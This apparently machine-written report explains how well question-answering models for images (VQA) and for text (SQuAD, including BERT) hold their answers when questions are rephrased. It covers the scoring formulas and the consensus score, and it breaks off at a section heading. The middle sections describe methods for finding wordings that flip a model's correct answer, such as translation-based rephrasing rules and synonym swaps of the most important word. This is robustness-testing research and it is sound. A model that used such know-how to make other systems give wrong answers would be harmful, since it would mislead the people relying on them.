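# Question rephrasing robustness in visual question answering and reading comprehension

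## What do these question-answering models do, and how are their answers scored?

Question rephrasing robustness is the degree to which a question-answering model keeps its answer when someone rephrases the question. A rephrasing has the same meaning as the original question, so it has the same correct answer. Robustness matters because someone who asks a phone app about the scene in front of them cannot know which wording suits the model. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019), Shah, Chen and colleagues asked a leading image model the same question about a basket in four ways, including "What is in the basket?" and "What can be seen inside the basket?". The model's four answers were banana, remote, paper and pizza.

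Research on question rephrasing developed around two tasks. In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language. In extractive reading comprehension, a model receives a passage and a question, and must answer by selecting a span of words from the passage.

### The two datasets

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected the first version of the VQA dataset, most of it from 204,721 photographs. Crowdworkers wrote three questions for each photograph. They were told to write questions that any person could answer by looking at it but that would stump an imaginary smart robot. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. Of the answers about photographs, 89% are single words, and 38% of the questions take a yes or a no. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson,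 He and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical example, in which the question "What room are they in?" accompanies a photograph of a room containing a stovetop and the answer is "kitchen".

A model could guess many of the answers without the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". To make guessing harder, they showed workers a question with 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers found no such image for 22% of the questions. For the rest, ten new workers answered each question about its new image. The enlarged set became VQA v2.0, which has 1,105,904 questions and 11,059,040 answers, according to the project's website, VQA.

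The standard dataset for text is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. The interface blocked copying and pasting and showed workers a reminder to use their own words. For example, one passage explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

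### How the models worked

Most VQA models of the period shared one design. *Pythia v0.1* (Jiang, Natarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes it as four modules that encode the question, extract features from the image, fuse the two (usually with attention) and classify over a set of answers. Anderson and colleagues' model, BUTD ("bottom-up top-down"), illustrates these steps well.

BUTD first uses an object detector to pick out up to 100 regions of the image, and each region i becomes a vector vᵢ of 2,048 numbers. A recurrent network reads the question one word at a time and turns it into a vector q. A small network uses vᵢ and q to score each region, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The model then represents the image as the weighted average of the region vectors. This weighting is called attention, and for the kitchen question the stovetop received the largest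 weight. The model passes the averaged image vector and q through learned layers, multiplies the results element by element, and uses the product to score 3,129 candidate answers. The candidates are the correct answers that appear more than eight times in the training data. The model answers with the highest-scoring candidate.

The model therefore uses the question twice, once when it weights the regions and again when it fuses them with q. A rewording that shifts q can change both steps. The model also picks a single answer from a list, so if "banana" and "remote" have nearly equal scores, a slight shift in those scores can change the answer.

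Three other image models recur in the rephrasing literature. MUTAN (Ben-younes, Cadene and colleagues, 2017) replaces the element-by-element product with a fusion in which every feature of the question can interact with every feature of the image. With vectors of about 2,048 numbers and 2,000 possible answers, a full table of these interactions would need on the order of ten billion parameters, so MUTAN factorises it into three matrices and a much smaller core. The version that Shah and colleagues tested also reads the question with a pretrained encoder for whole sentences, while the other models use word-level encodings. Pythia is a retuned BUTD with a better training schedule and more data. BUTD won the annual VQA Challenge in 2017 and Pythia won it in 2018, each as an ensemble of 30 models. BAN, from *Bilinear Attention Networks* (2018), computes attention between the individual words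 of the question and the image regions, using up to eight attention maps. Shah and colleagues report that, as single models on one of the VQA v2.0 test sets, these three models and BUTD ranged from 63.2% accuracy for MUTAN to 69.6% for BAN.

The reading comprehension models had no list of answers to choose from. *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019) describes the usual method, in which the model outputs one probability distribution over the words of the passage for where the answer starts and another for where it ends. The end cannot come before the start. In the precipitation passage, both distributions should peak on "gravity". The models that come up most often are BiDAF (2016), DrQA (2017) and BERT (2018), of which BERT is the strongest. Google pretrained BERT on a large body of text before it was trained on SQuAD, where it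 scored above the human baseline.

### Scoring a single answer

Ten people looking at one photograph may well disagree, and more than one of them can be right. Agrawal and colleagues mention an object that might be "white", "tan" or "off-white". Their score for a model's answer is

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of the ten annotators who gave that same answer. Suppose six annotators wrote "white", three "off-white" and one "tan". A model that answers "white" or "off-white" scores 1, and one that answers "tan" scores 0.33.

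The official code computes the score against every possible set of nine of the ten annotators and averages the ten results, which makes machine scores comparable to human ones. For "off-white", which three annotators wrote, three of the ten sets leave out one of them and give 2/3, while the other seven give 1, so the average is (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 0.9. An answer that matches one annotator scores 0.3, one that matches two scores 0.6, and one that matches four or more scores 1.

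Before comparing answers, the scoring code converts them to lower case, removes articles and most punctuation, and changes number words to digits, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. It does not account for synonyms, so "happy" does not match "joyful".

More awkwardly for work on rephrasing, opposite answers can both get full marks. If six annotators said yes and four said no, either answer scores 1, so a model that switches from yes to no when someone rewords the question loses no points. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that, under this formula, always answering "yes" scores 71% on the yes/no questions of the first VQA dataset, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them.

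SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of predictions that are identical to any one of the human answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the human answer, and recall is the share of the human answer's words that occur in the prediction. If the prediction is "monsoon trough" and the human answer is "movement of the monsoon trough", both predicted words occur in the human answer, so precision is 1. The human answer has four words without "the", so recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several human answers, the highest F1 is used, and the dataset score is the average over questions.

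Rajpurkar and colleagues took the monsoon example from real disagreements between annotators, most of which were about where an answer should begin and end. When they scored one person's answers against the others' on the first release's test set, they got 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1. For version 1.1, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.3 and 91.2.

### Accuracy drop, flip rate and consistency

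All of these scores grade one answer at a time. To study rephrasing, a researcher has to compare two or more answers, and there are several ways to do it which can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then one rephrasing of each, and suppose each question has exactly one right answer:

| | Right on the rephrasing | Wrong on the rephrasing | Total |
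|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong on the original | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 70% on the original questions to 67% on their rephrasings, an accuracy drop of 3 points. A reader who saw only that drop would conclude that wording hardly matters to this model.

A flip is a change in the answer, whether or not either answer is correct. Ten answers went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, which makes at least 17 flips. There may be more, because the model could have given two different wrong answers to any of the 23 questions it got wrong both times. The flip rate over all 100 questions is therefore between 17% and 40%, and the table doesn't contain enough information to narrow that range. Some studies count only the questions that the model first got right, which gives a rate of 10 out of 70, or 14%. The flip rate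 also depends on what counts as a change. If the test compares strings, a model that goes from "monsoon trough" to "movement of the monsoon trough" has flipped, though a person would hardly call it a new answer.

Consistency is agreement among a model's answers to questions that are equivalent or logically linked. For pairs of rephrasings, it equals 100% minus the flip rate and ranges here from 60% to 83%. Larger groups allow other measures, such as the consensus score, which credits a subset of the group's questions only if the model answers all of them correctly. Consistency also covers implied questions, whose answers follow from another question and its answer.

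### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Gan and Ng give an example using a passage in which the growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe "flattened". When asked "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?", the model answered "flattened". When they changed "What was happening to" to "What was going on with", it answered "growth".

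Overstability, the opposite fault, is keeping the same answer when the wording changes in a way that matters, such as from "Is the man standing?" to "Is the man sitting?". Models could easily learn to do this from VQA data. Goyal and colleagues found that on the first VQA dataset, answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image, scores 87%. This does not prove that any model followed that strategy. But when they tested the winner of the 2016 challenge, trained on the old data, its accuracy was 54.2% on their balanced images and 60.4% on the old ones, which suggests it had relied on such patterns.

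Oversensitivity and overstability can coexist in one model and may well have the same cause. Gan and Ng cite earlier work which found that SQuAD models tend to match strings. They return a phrase of the right type, such as a date, near the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question. A harmless synonym in the question can therefore change which part matches best, while a small word that reverses the question's meaning may not. Overstability also limits what a low flip rate can prove, since a model that answers "yes" to every question never flips.

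Ordinary benchmark scores did little to expose oversensitivity. Rajpurkar and colleagues split the SQuAD articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. The test passages were new to a model, but the same kind of worker wrote the questions using the same interface. Gan and Ng argue that when test data has the same distribution as training data, scores tend to overestimate how well a model will do on other data. VQA v2.0 pairs the same wording with two images, and SQuAD collects several people's answers to a question but no rewordings of it. Neither dataset was designed to test a model on two wordings of the same question about the same image or passage, so neither could reveal whether rewording changed the model's answer.

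The SQuAD paper contained an early hint that models may be sensitive to wording. Its baseline, a logistic regression model, did worse the more a question's grammar differed from that of the sentence containing the answer, while human scores stayed level. But that comparison ran across different questions, so it could not separate the effect of awkward wording from the difficulty of the question.

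## Can a fixed rewriting rule turn a right answer wrong?

To separate the effect of a question's wording from its difficulty, a researcher has to change the words but keep the meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automated this in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. Their program searches for rephrasings that turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, then derives find-and-replace rules that do the same to many questions. One rule changes "What" to "Which" before a noun. When "What color is the jet?" became "Which color is the jet?", an image model's answer changed from gray to white.

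They tested two question-answering models. One was BiDAF, a text model trained on SQuAD. The other was an image model that picks one of four answers to each question. It came from Visual7W, a 2016 dataset separate from VQA.

### From one flip to a rule

The program paraphrases a question x by translating it into Portuguese and French and then back into English, which yields a list of alternatives x′, each with a probability P(x′|x). Translation models give unnatural English a low probability, so P reflects fluency as well as meaning.

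These probabilities are hard to compare between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share its probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues' conference slides illustrate this with "good movie", which comes back unchanged with probability 0.35 and as "good film" with probability 0.34. The single word "good" comes back unchanged with probability 0.7 and as "great" with 0.2. The program therefore divides by the probability of getting the original back:

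S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

"Good film" scores 0.34 / 0.35, or 0.97, and "great" scores 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29. A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its score reaches a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a sample of paraphrases and set the threshold at 0.0008, the value that best separated the good ones from the bad. This is lenient, since a paraphrase can pass while being 1,000 times less probable than the original.

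The program then gives the model the paraphrases until the answer changes or the scores fall below the threshold. It needs access only to the model's answers, not its internals. The image model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" and "green" to "What colour is the tray?". Ribeiro and colleagues call such a rephrasing a semantically equivalent adversary.

To turn single flips into rules, the program finds the smallest stretch of words that changed. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the simplest rule is "What" to "Which". The program also proposes rules that include the neighbouring word, such as "What color" to "Which color", and rules that replace a word with its part of speech, such as "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN".

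Most of these candidates are useless, so the program filters them. It drops any rule that produces an equivalent question less than 90% of the time. "What" to "Which" fails because it also creates "Which is he doing?". From the rest, the program picks a small set R that maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x))

where r(x) is the question after rule r, and SEA is 1 if the new question is equivalent and changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each question counts only once, at the score of its best rule, so there is no gain from adding "What color" to "Which color" once the set contains "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN". Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard. The program adds one rule at a time, always the one that helps most, which guarantees at least 63% of the maximum. Finally, a person looks at the rules and rejects any that change the meaning. The results are semantically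 equivalent adversarial rules, or SEARs.

### What the rules did

The last column gives the share of the model's right answers on the validation data that became wrong.

| Model | Rule | Example after the change | Answer before → after | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which color is the jet? | gray → white | 3.9% |
| Image | Who is, What has → Who's, What's | Who's holding the baby? | woman → man | 3.3% |
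| Image | color → colour | What colour is the tray? | pink → green | 2.2% |
| Image | Where is, How is → Where's, How's | Where's the jet? | sky → airport | 2.1% |
| Text | ? → ?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| Text | What VERB → So what VERB | So what was Ghandi's work called? | Satyagraha → Civil Disobedience | 2% |
| Text | What VERB (past tense) → And what VERB | And what was Kenneth Swezey's job? | journalist → sleep | 2% |
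| Text | What is → What's | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions → Teachers in Wales | 2% |
| Text | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal → wool | 1% |

Some of these flips have an obvious cause. The image model's training questions all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", never with "Which". Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that "colour" causes trouble because the training data is mostly American.

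The percentages look small partly because the denominator includes questions that a rule leaves unchanged. Nie (2019), in a reading-group post on *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, points out that if only 2.2% of the questions contained the word "color", a rule that flipped the answers to 2.2% of all questions would have succeeded every time it applied. The paper does not report how many questions each rule altered, so readers can't tell how often a rule causes an error when it applies.

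The figures also count only flips from right to wrong. The image model answered 55.6% of the validation questions correctly, so losing 3.9% of those correct answers lowers accuracy by about 2.2 points, or less if the rule also corrected some wrong answers.

A few of the text model's flips are arguably not errors. When "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" became "What's the oncorhynchus also called?", the answer changed from "chum salmon" to "keta", and chum salmon is the species *Oncorhynchus keta*. The new answer in the Rhine example is clearly wrong, because an extra question mark led the model to give the population of Cologne as the length of the river.

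### Could people find the same failures?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two human studies, on the image model and on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, but none on SQuAD.

The first study used 100 questions that the image model had answered correctly. For each question, three crowdworkers had ten attempts each to reword it so that the answer changed, with immediate feedback. Each worker then chose the successful rewording closest in meaning to the original, and at least ten other workers rated how well it kept that meaning. The workers found an acceptable rewording in 34% of the 300 cases, and the program's top suggestion was acceptable in 36%. The figure rose to 45% when workers chose from the program's five best suggestions. In 48% of the comparisons between workers and the program alone, neither found an acceptable rewording.

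The program's rewordings changed about 6 characters on average (such as "men" to "males"), while people changed about 18 and restructured the sentence. For example, one worker turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?". The program rarely produces a question like that because it uses translation, which tends to preserve sentence structure.

In the second study, 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing wrote up to ten rules of their own. They spent 17 minutes on average, and their rules flipped 3.0% of the image model's right answers. They then spent 10 minutes reviewing 20 of the program's rules, and the ones they accepted flipped 14.2%. The two sets together flipped 15.7%, so the experts' own rules added little.

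The experts accepted only 8.7 of the 20 rules on average, even though every rule had passed the program's 90% filter. According to the *Supplementary Materials for ACL 2018 Paper* (2018), they had thorough instructions to accept a rule only if it kept the meaning. They rejected a rule that changed "on" to "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?". The translation score is evidently unreliable for prepositions, and without the human check the results would have included many false failures.

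At least 20 of the 26 experts approved each of the four image-model rules in the table. Ribeiro and colleagues applied these rules to the training questions, added the altered copies to the training data and retrained the model. On altered validation questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. The ordinary error rate rose from 44.4% to 45.7%, which they attributed to normal variation between training runs. However, they tested the retrained model on the same four rules they had used to train it, so the result doesn't show whether it became steadier under other rewordings.

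### Does "So what" keep the meaning?

The 26 experts never saw the SQuAD rules, so the claim that "So what" is harmless is based on the translation score and the researchers' own judgement.

"So what was Ghandi's work called?" has the same correct answer as the question without "so". If a rephrasing only has to preserve the correct answer, the rule that adds "so" is acceptable. Nie makes the related point that two sentences can have the same effect in a task without being synonyms, and that there is no precise definition of sameness of meaning.

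In conversation, speakers often put "so" before a question to show that they are now getting to something that had been waiting. In *Constituting and maintaining activities across sequences*, a study of informal medical encounters, Heritage and Sorjonen (1994) found that "and" before a question links it to earlier questions and answers, as if the speaker were going down a list. A SQuAD question has nothing before it for "so" or "and" to refer to. A person would probably find the wording slightly odd and give the same answer anyway. It therefore seems fair to count these flips as failures, though they test tolerance of a conversational style more than understanding of a paraphrase.

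Even "which" and "what" are not quite equivalent. Dayal (2017), in *Deconstructing the D in D-linking*, treats "which" plus a noun as inherently tied to the surrounding discourse, and "what" as tied to it only if the context supports that reading. Roughly, "Which health problem did Tesla have?" suggests a known set of problems to choose from. The multiple-choice image questions come with such a set. SQuAD questions don't, but changing "what" to "which" still leaves their correct answer the same.

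### Replacing the word that matters most

Another way to look for failures is to find the word a model relies on most and replace it. Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek (2018), in *Are you tough enough?*, did this with three SQuAD models: DrQA, BiDAF and QANet. They identified the word using LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's behaviour around one example and treats each word's coefficient as its importance. They then replaced the most important word in three ways, with 500 questions for each.

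For the first set, they drew synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of word senses, and from a context-aware language model, and human annotators checked and corrected the results. For the second, they used the word with the closest vector in GloVe, the word representations the models had been trained on. For the third, they used a random word. In "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?", "people" became "citizens" in the first set, "those" in the second and "random" in the third.

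They tested only questions that had received a correct answer in the original wording. The table gives the share still answered correctly.

| Model | Checked synonym | Closest vector | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | 64% | 69% | 43% |
| BiDAF | 65% | 70% | 48% |
| QANet | 70% | 72% | 51% |

Swapping in a synonym that people had approved therefore turned 30% to 36% of the models' right answers wrong. These losses are far larger than those from the SEARs, but every question here had its most important word replaced, while most SEARs don't change most questions. Some of the loss may also come from imperfect synonyms, since not everyone who lived in Warsaw, for example, was a citizen.

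Rychalska and colleagues stress that all three models coped better when a word was replaced by the one with the closest vector than by a true synonym. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, so opposites such as "up" and "down" can be nearest neighbours, and these replacements seriously altered the meaning of 37% of the questions. However, the gap is only 2 to 5 points, and with at most 500 different questions in each set, chance could account for much of it. A stronger result is that DrQA changed its answer on only 37% of the questions whose meaning had seriously changed. It was therefore overstable when the meaning changed, as well as oversensitive to synonyms.

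Retraining made DrQA less sensitive to rewording in general, even when the new wording should have changed its answer. Rychalska and colleagues added three copies of each training question, each with one random word missing. Accuracy on questions reworded with synonyms rose from 64% to 70%, but the share of meaning-changing questions on which DrQA changed its answer fell from 37% to 30%.

Later work on synonym replacement suggests that the human check was worthwhile. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that 38% of the texts altered by two leading automatic methods contained new grammatical errors. When they tightened the methods' checks to match human judgements of meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang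 (2022) traced some invalid substitutes to using WordNet without considering which sense a word has in the sentence.

Replacing a word can also change the model's explanation without changing its answer. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025), which concerns models that explain their answers about images, gives an example in which "Is this room clean?" became "Is this room neat?". The model still answered yes, but explained its answer by saying that there was a toilet and a sink.

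### Searching for failures and sampling rephrasings

Ribeiro and colleagues searched for failures by querying the model under test, and Rychalska and colleagues used the model to choose which word to replace. Such a search can show whether some harmless rewording breaks the model, but it gives a poor estimate of how often an ordinary rewording would. Suppose each of ten paraphrases of a question has an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer. A user who uses one of them gets a flipped answer 5% of the time, while a search through all ten finds a flip for about 40% of questions.

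Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, directly measure what searching adds. They used a method similar in purpose to LIME to find the words on which a VQA model relied most, which were generic ones such as "what", "many" and "how". They then put short phrases containing such words in front of every question. "In not a lot of words", "in not many words" and "what is the answer to" each cut accuracy from 61.1% to between 31.7% and 35.5%, a drop of 26 to 29 points. Equally empty phrases without those words, such as "tell me" and "answer this", cut it to between 49.8% and 55.7%, a drop of 5 to 11 points.

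The gap is wider when a question counts as right only if the model answers it correctly with every phrase. By that standard, accuracy was 19% with the three chosen phrases and 46.9% with three others. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) extended the approach to a newer model, the 2019 version of Pythia. The strongest phrases lowered its accuracy from 53% to about the 35% it scored with no question.

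The percentage attached to a SEAR is a true count of what would happen on the validation data if, for example, everyone who wrote "What color" wrote "Which color" instead. But the program picked the rule because it caused errors on that same data, so the figure is likely to be somewhat lower on new questions. Ribeiro and colleagues also did not count how often people write "Which", "colour" or a double question mark. Their slides describe the "Which" flip as a bug that is likely in the real world, and it is easy to believe that flips caused by contractions and British spelling are likely too.

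The main advantage of rules is that they identify the words responsible. A developer who learns that "colour" breaks a model can fix it quickly, whereas an overall flip rate doesn't show what to fix. Estimating how a model would perform for users requires rephrasings produced without regard to the model's answers. Gan and Ng generated theirs for SQuAD without querying any of the models they tested, aiming to better indicate performance in actual use, and Shah and colleagues asked people to write theirs for VQA.

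## How far did visual question answering models fall when people rephrased the questions?

Shah and colleagues had people rephrase questions from VQA v2.0, without help from any model, and tested four leading VQA models from 2017 and 2018 on the rephrasings. The models' accuracy was 9 to 12 points lower than on the original questions. They released the rephrasings as a dataset, VQA-Rephrasings, and introduced the consensus score, which measures how often a model gets several wordings of one question right. The accuracy figures are fairly reliable, but the consensus scores are less so, because four of the seven published sets of scores are inconsistent with the formula that defines them.

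### How people wrote the rephrasings

The validation set of VQA v2.0 has 214,354 questions about 40,504 images. Shah and colleagues picked one question at random for each image and collected three rephrasings of it. The resulting dataset has 162,016 questions, of which 121,512 are rephrasings, and none of the models trained on it.

The writers saw the original question and its correct answer, but not the image. In the instructions, included in the paper's supplement, Shah and colleagues suggested making the question more succinct, replacing common words with synonyms or changing the word order. They also suggested that writers consider how they would have asked the question themselves. They ruled out very minor changes and told writers not to use the same strategy for all three rephrasings.

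The instructions included three bad rephrasings of "What color are the plastic utensils?", to which the answer was white:

- "Do you think the plastic utensils are white in color?" takes a yes or a no instead of a colour.
- "What color are the utensils?" leaves out "plastic".
- "Plastic utensils, what color?" is ungrammatical.

Shah and colleagues had tried four versions of the instructions on 50 questions, varying whether writers saw good or bad examples. They judged by inspection that writers did best when shown only bad ones.

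In a second stage, annotators compared each rephrasing with its original and flagged the rephrasing if the two questions would have different answers or if the grammar was wrong. They flagged 1,320 rephrasings, about 1%, and writers then replaced them.

The ban on minor tweaks keeps out most changes like "What is" to "What's", although Ribeiro and colleagues had found that models fail on those too. The grammar rule keeps out clipped questions like "Plastic utensils, what color?", which a person in a hurry might well type into a phone. The remaining questions are mostly full sentences that differ from the original in several words. Questions in VQA-Rephrasings average 7.15 words, compared with 6.32 in VQA v2.0. The mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech is similar in the two datasets, so the writers didn't simply pad the questions with adjectives and adverbs.

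### Do the rephrasings keep the meaning?

Many of the examples that Shah and colleagues print clearly do. "Where is the nike sign?" became "What is the location of the nike sign?", and "What game are they playing?" became "What is everyone playing?". Others are more doubtful:

| Rephrasing | Original question | How the answer could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Do you know how many parking meters are there? | How many parking meters do you see? | Taken literally, the rephrasing asks for a yes or a no |
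| Do you know the plane's current altitude? | How high is the plane in the sky? | Taken literally, the rephrasing asks for a yes or a no |
| Are all of the ducks on the water swimming? | Are all the ducks swimming? | Ducks on the bank no longer count |
| Is this meal healthy? | Is this a low calorie meal? | A healthy meal can be high in calories |
| Is the pattern on pillows and bedspread similar? | Do the pillows match the bedspread? | They could match in colour only |
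| Are there more yachts or fishing boats? | Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats? | A harbour for yachts could hold more fishing boats that day |

Some of these problems were hard to avoid because the writers weren't shown the image. A writer who can't see whether there are ducks on the bank has no reason to notice that "on the water" matters. Neither stage collected new answers to the rephrasings from people looking at the image, and Shah and colleagues report no human score on them. The grammar check also missed some errors, such as "Would turning left considered safe in this picture?"

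Almost anyone asked "Do you know how many parking meters are there?" would reply with a number. A model that answers "yes" has understood the literal question but gets no credit. That seems fair for a system meant to help people, since people do ask questions this way. But the question tests whether a model recognises an indirect request, which is a different skill from recognising a paraphrase. The wording can also mislead a model trained on VQA data, where "yes" was very often the right answer to questions that began "Do you see a".

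A rough calculation suggests that bad rephrasings don't account for the whole loss of accuracy. Suppose that a model scored zero on every bad rephrasing and did as well on the good ones as on the originals. To produce the published losses, 14% of the rephrasings would have to be bad for the model that lost least, and 21% for the model that lost most. Annotators flagged only 1%. They were evidently lenient, but many of the doubtful rephrasings would keep the same answer for most images, so a model that handled wording well would still get most of them right. Bad rephrasings may well have lowered the models' accuracy by a few points, but nobody can estimate the effect more precisely without a human score.

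### The accuracy drop

Shah and colleagues scored each model separately on the 40,504 original questions and on their rephrasings, using the standard VQA accuracy.

| Model | Originals | Rephrasings | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08% | 46.87% | 12.21 |
| BUTD | 61.51% | 51.22% | 10.29 |
| Pythia | 64.08% | 54.20% | 9.88 |
| BAN | 64.97% | 55.87% | 9.10 |

These losses are large by the field's standards. BAN, the strongest of the four models, scored lower on the rephrasings than MUTAN, the weakest, scored on the original questions. With so many questions, chance could move any of these scores by only a few tenths of a point.

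The better a model did on the original questions, the less it fell on the rephrased ones. MUTAN fell the most, even though its whole-sentence encoder might be expected to handle rewording better. But MUTAN also used different image features from the other models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the encoder helped or hurt.

Shah and colleagues did not publish a flip rate, but the accuracy drops set a minimum for it. A changed answer can lower accuracy on a question by at most 1, so BAN's average drop of 0.091 means that at least 9.1% of the rephrasings got a different answer from the original question. For MUTAN the minimum is 12.2%. The true rates were almost certainly higher, because many changed answers do not lower accuracy.

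Part of the drop may come from an unfamiliar style of question. The original questions came from the same workers, following the same instructions, as the training questions. The rephrasings came from people doing a different task, who had to avoid the original wording. Models trained on questions in the style of the rephrasings might have done worse on the originals. The result would be just as relevant to users, because their questions don't follow the VQA style either.

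Shah and colleagues also plotted where Pythia's attention fell as the wording changed. In one example, the right answer was "yellow", and Pythia answered "yellow" to two wordings and "blue" to the other two. For some of the wordings, it failed to attend to the relevant part of the image. This fits the idea that rewording a question can change the answer by shifting the weights on the image regions. But they chose the example to illustrate the point, and it can't establish that the shift in attention caused the error.

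All four models scored lower on the 40,504 sampled original questions than on the full validation set the sample came from. The gap is 1.1 points for BAN and 3.5 for BUTD, which is more than chance should produce in a random sample this large. Taking one question per image gives extra weight to images with few questions, which might explain some of the gap. The comparison between each model's two scores in the table is still fair, because both scores cover the same images and the same underlying questions.

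### How the consensus score works

An accuracy drop compares two averages, so flips in opposite directions can cancel out. The consensus score instead looks at each group of four questions, made up of an original and its three rephrasings. For one group,

CS(k) = subsets of k questions with every answer correct / all subsets of k questions

and the model's score is the average over all groups.

Suppose a model gives the right number for three of the four parking-meter questions but wrongly answers "yes" to the one that begins "Do you know". CS(1) is the share of single questions it answers correctly, which is 0.75. The four questions form six pairs, and the model answers both questions correctly in three of them, so CS(2) is 0.5. They also form four sets of three, and the model answers all three questions correctly in only one, so CS(3) is 0.25. CS(4) is 0 because the only set of four includes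 the wrong answer.

| Right answers in the group | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an example from Shah and colleagues, the model answered yes to two of four wordings of "Is it safe to turn left?" and no to the other two. If all ten annotators agreed on either yes or no, two of the model's answers were right. The four wordings together then score 0.5 on CS(1), 0.17 on CS(2), and 0 on CS(3) and CS(4).

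An answer counts as correct here if its VQA accuracy is above zero, meaning at least one of the ten annotators gave it. This is generous, because in the earlier example a model could answer "white", "off-white" and "tan" across the four wordings and still get a perfect CS(4).

CS(4) also requires the answers to be correct. A model that answers "pizza" to all four questions about the basket is perfectly consistent, but it gets zero if no annotator wrote "pizza". A low CS(4) can therefore result from inconsistent answers or from consistently wrong ones, so the score is not 100% minus a flip rate.

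The fall from CS(1) to CS(4) is a better measure of consistency than CS(4) alone. If a model always gave the same answer to all four wordings, every group would be entirely right or entirely wrong, and the four scores would be equal. Any group that mixes right and wrong answers raises CS(1) without raising CS(4). The scores can never rise as k increases, so a fall is unsurprising, but its size matters.

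### Do the published scores fit the formula?

Shah and colleagues published consensus scores for the four models and for versions of three of them that they trained with cycle consistency, a method that generates rephrasings during training. These versions are marked CC. The last column, calculated for this report from their scores, gives the share of groups in which exactly two of the four answers were right.

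| Model | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) | Groups with exactly two right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 56.68 | 43.63 | 38.94 | 32.76 | −8.9% |
| BUTD | 60.55 | 46.96 | 40.54 | 34.47 | 2.1% |
| BUTD + CC | 61.66 | 50.79 | 44.68 | 42.55 | 23.9% |
| Pythia | 63.43 | 52.03 | 45.94 | 39.49 | −2.2% |
| Pythia + CC | 64.36 | 55.45 | 50.92 | 44.30 | −12.5% |
| BAN | 64.88 | 53.08 | 47.45 | 39.87 | −11.7% |
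| BAN + CC | 65.77 | 56.94 | 51.76 | 48.18 | 9.6% |

A share of groups can't be negative, so the scores for MUTAN, Pythia, Pythia + CC and BAN can't all have come from the stated formula.

To see where the last column comes from, let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shares of groups with exactly two, three and four right answers. Each group contributes the amount shown in the earlier table, so

CS(4) = p₄

CS(3) = p₄ + p₃/4

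CS(2) = p₄ + p₃/2 + p₂/6

Taking CS(2), subtracting twice CS(3) and adding CS(4) cancels p₃ and p₄ and leaves p₂/6. Therefore

p₂ = 6 × (CS(2) − 2 × CS(3) + CS(4))

For BAN this is 6 × (53.08 − 94.90 + 39.87), or −11.7%. Rounding in the published scores could shift the result by at most 0.12 points, far too little to resolve the problem even in Pythia's row.

Small errors in the scores could explain the mismatch. Raising CS(4) alone by 0.4 points for Pythia and by 1.5 to 2.1 points for the other three models would be enough to remove the negative shares. The errors could also be in CS(2) or CS(3), and the arithmetic can't show which column is wrong.

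### Where could the mismatch come from?

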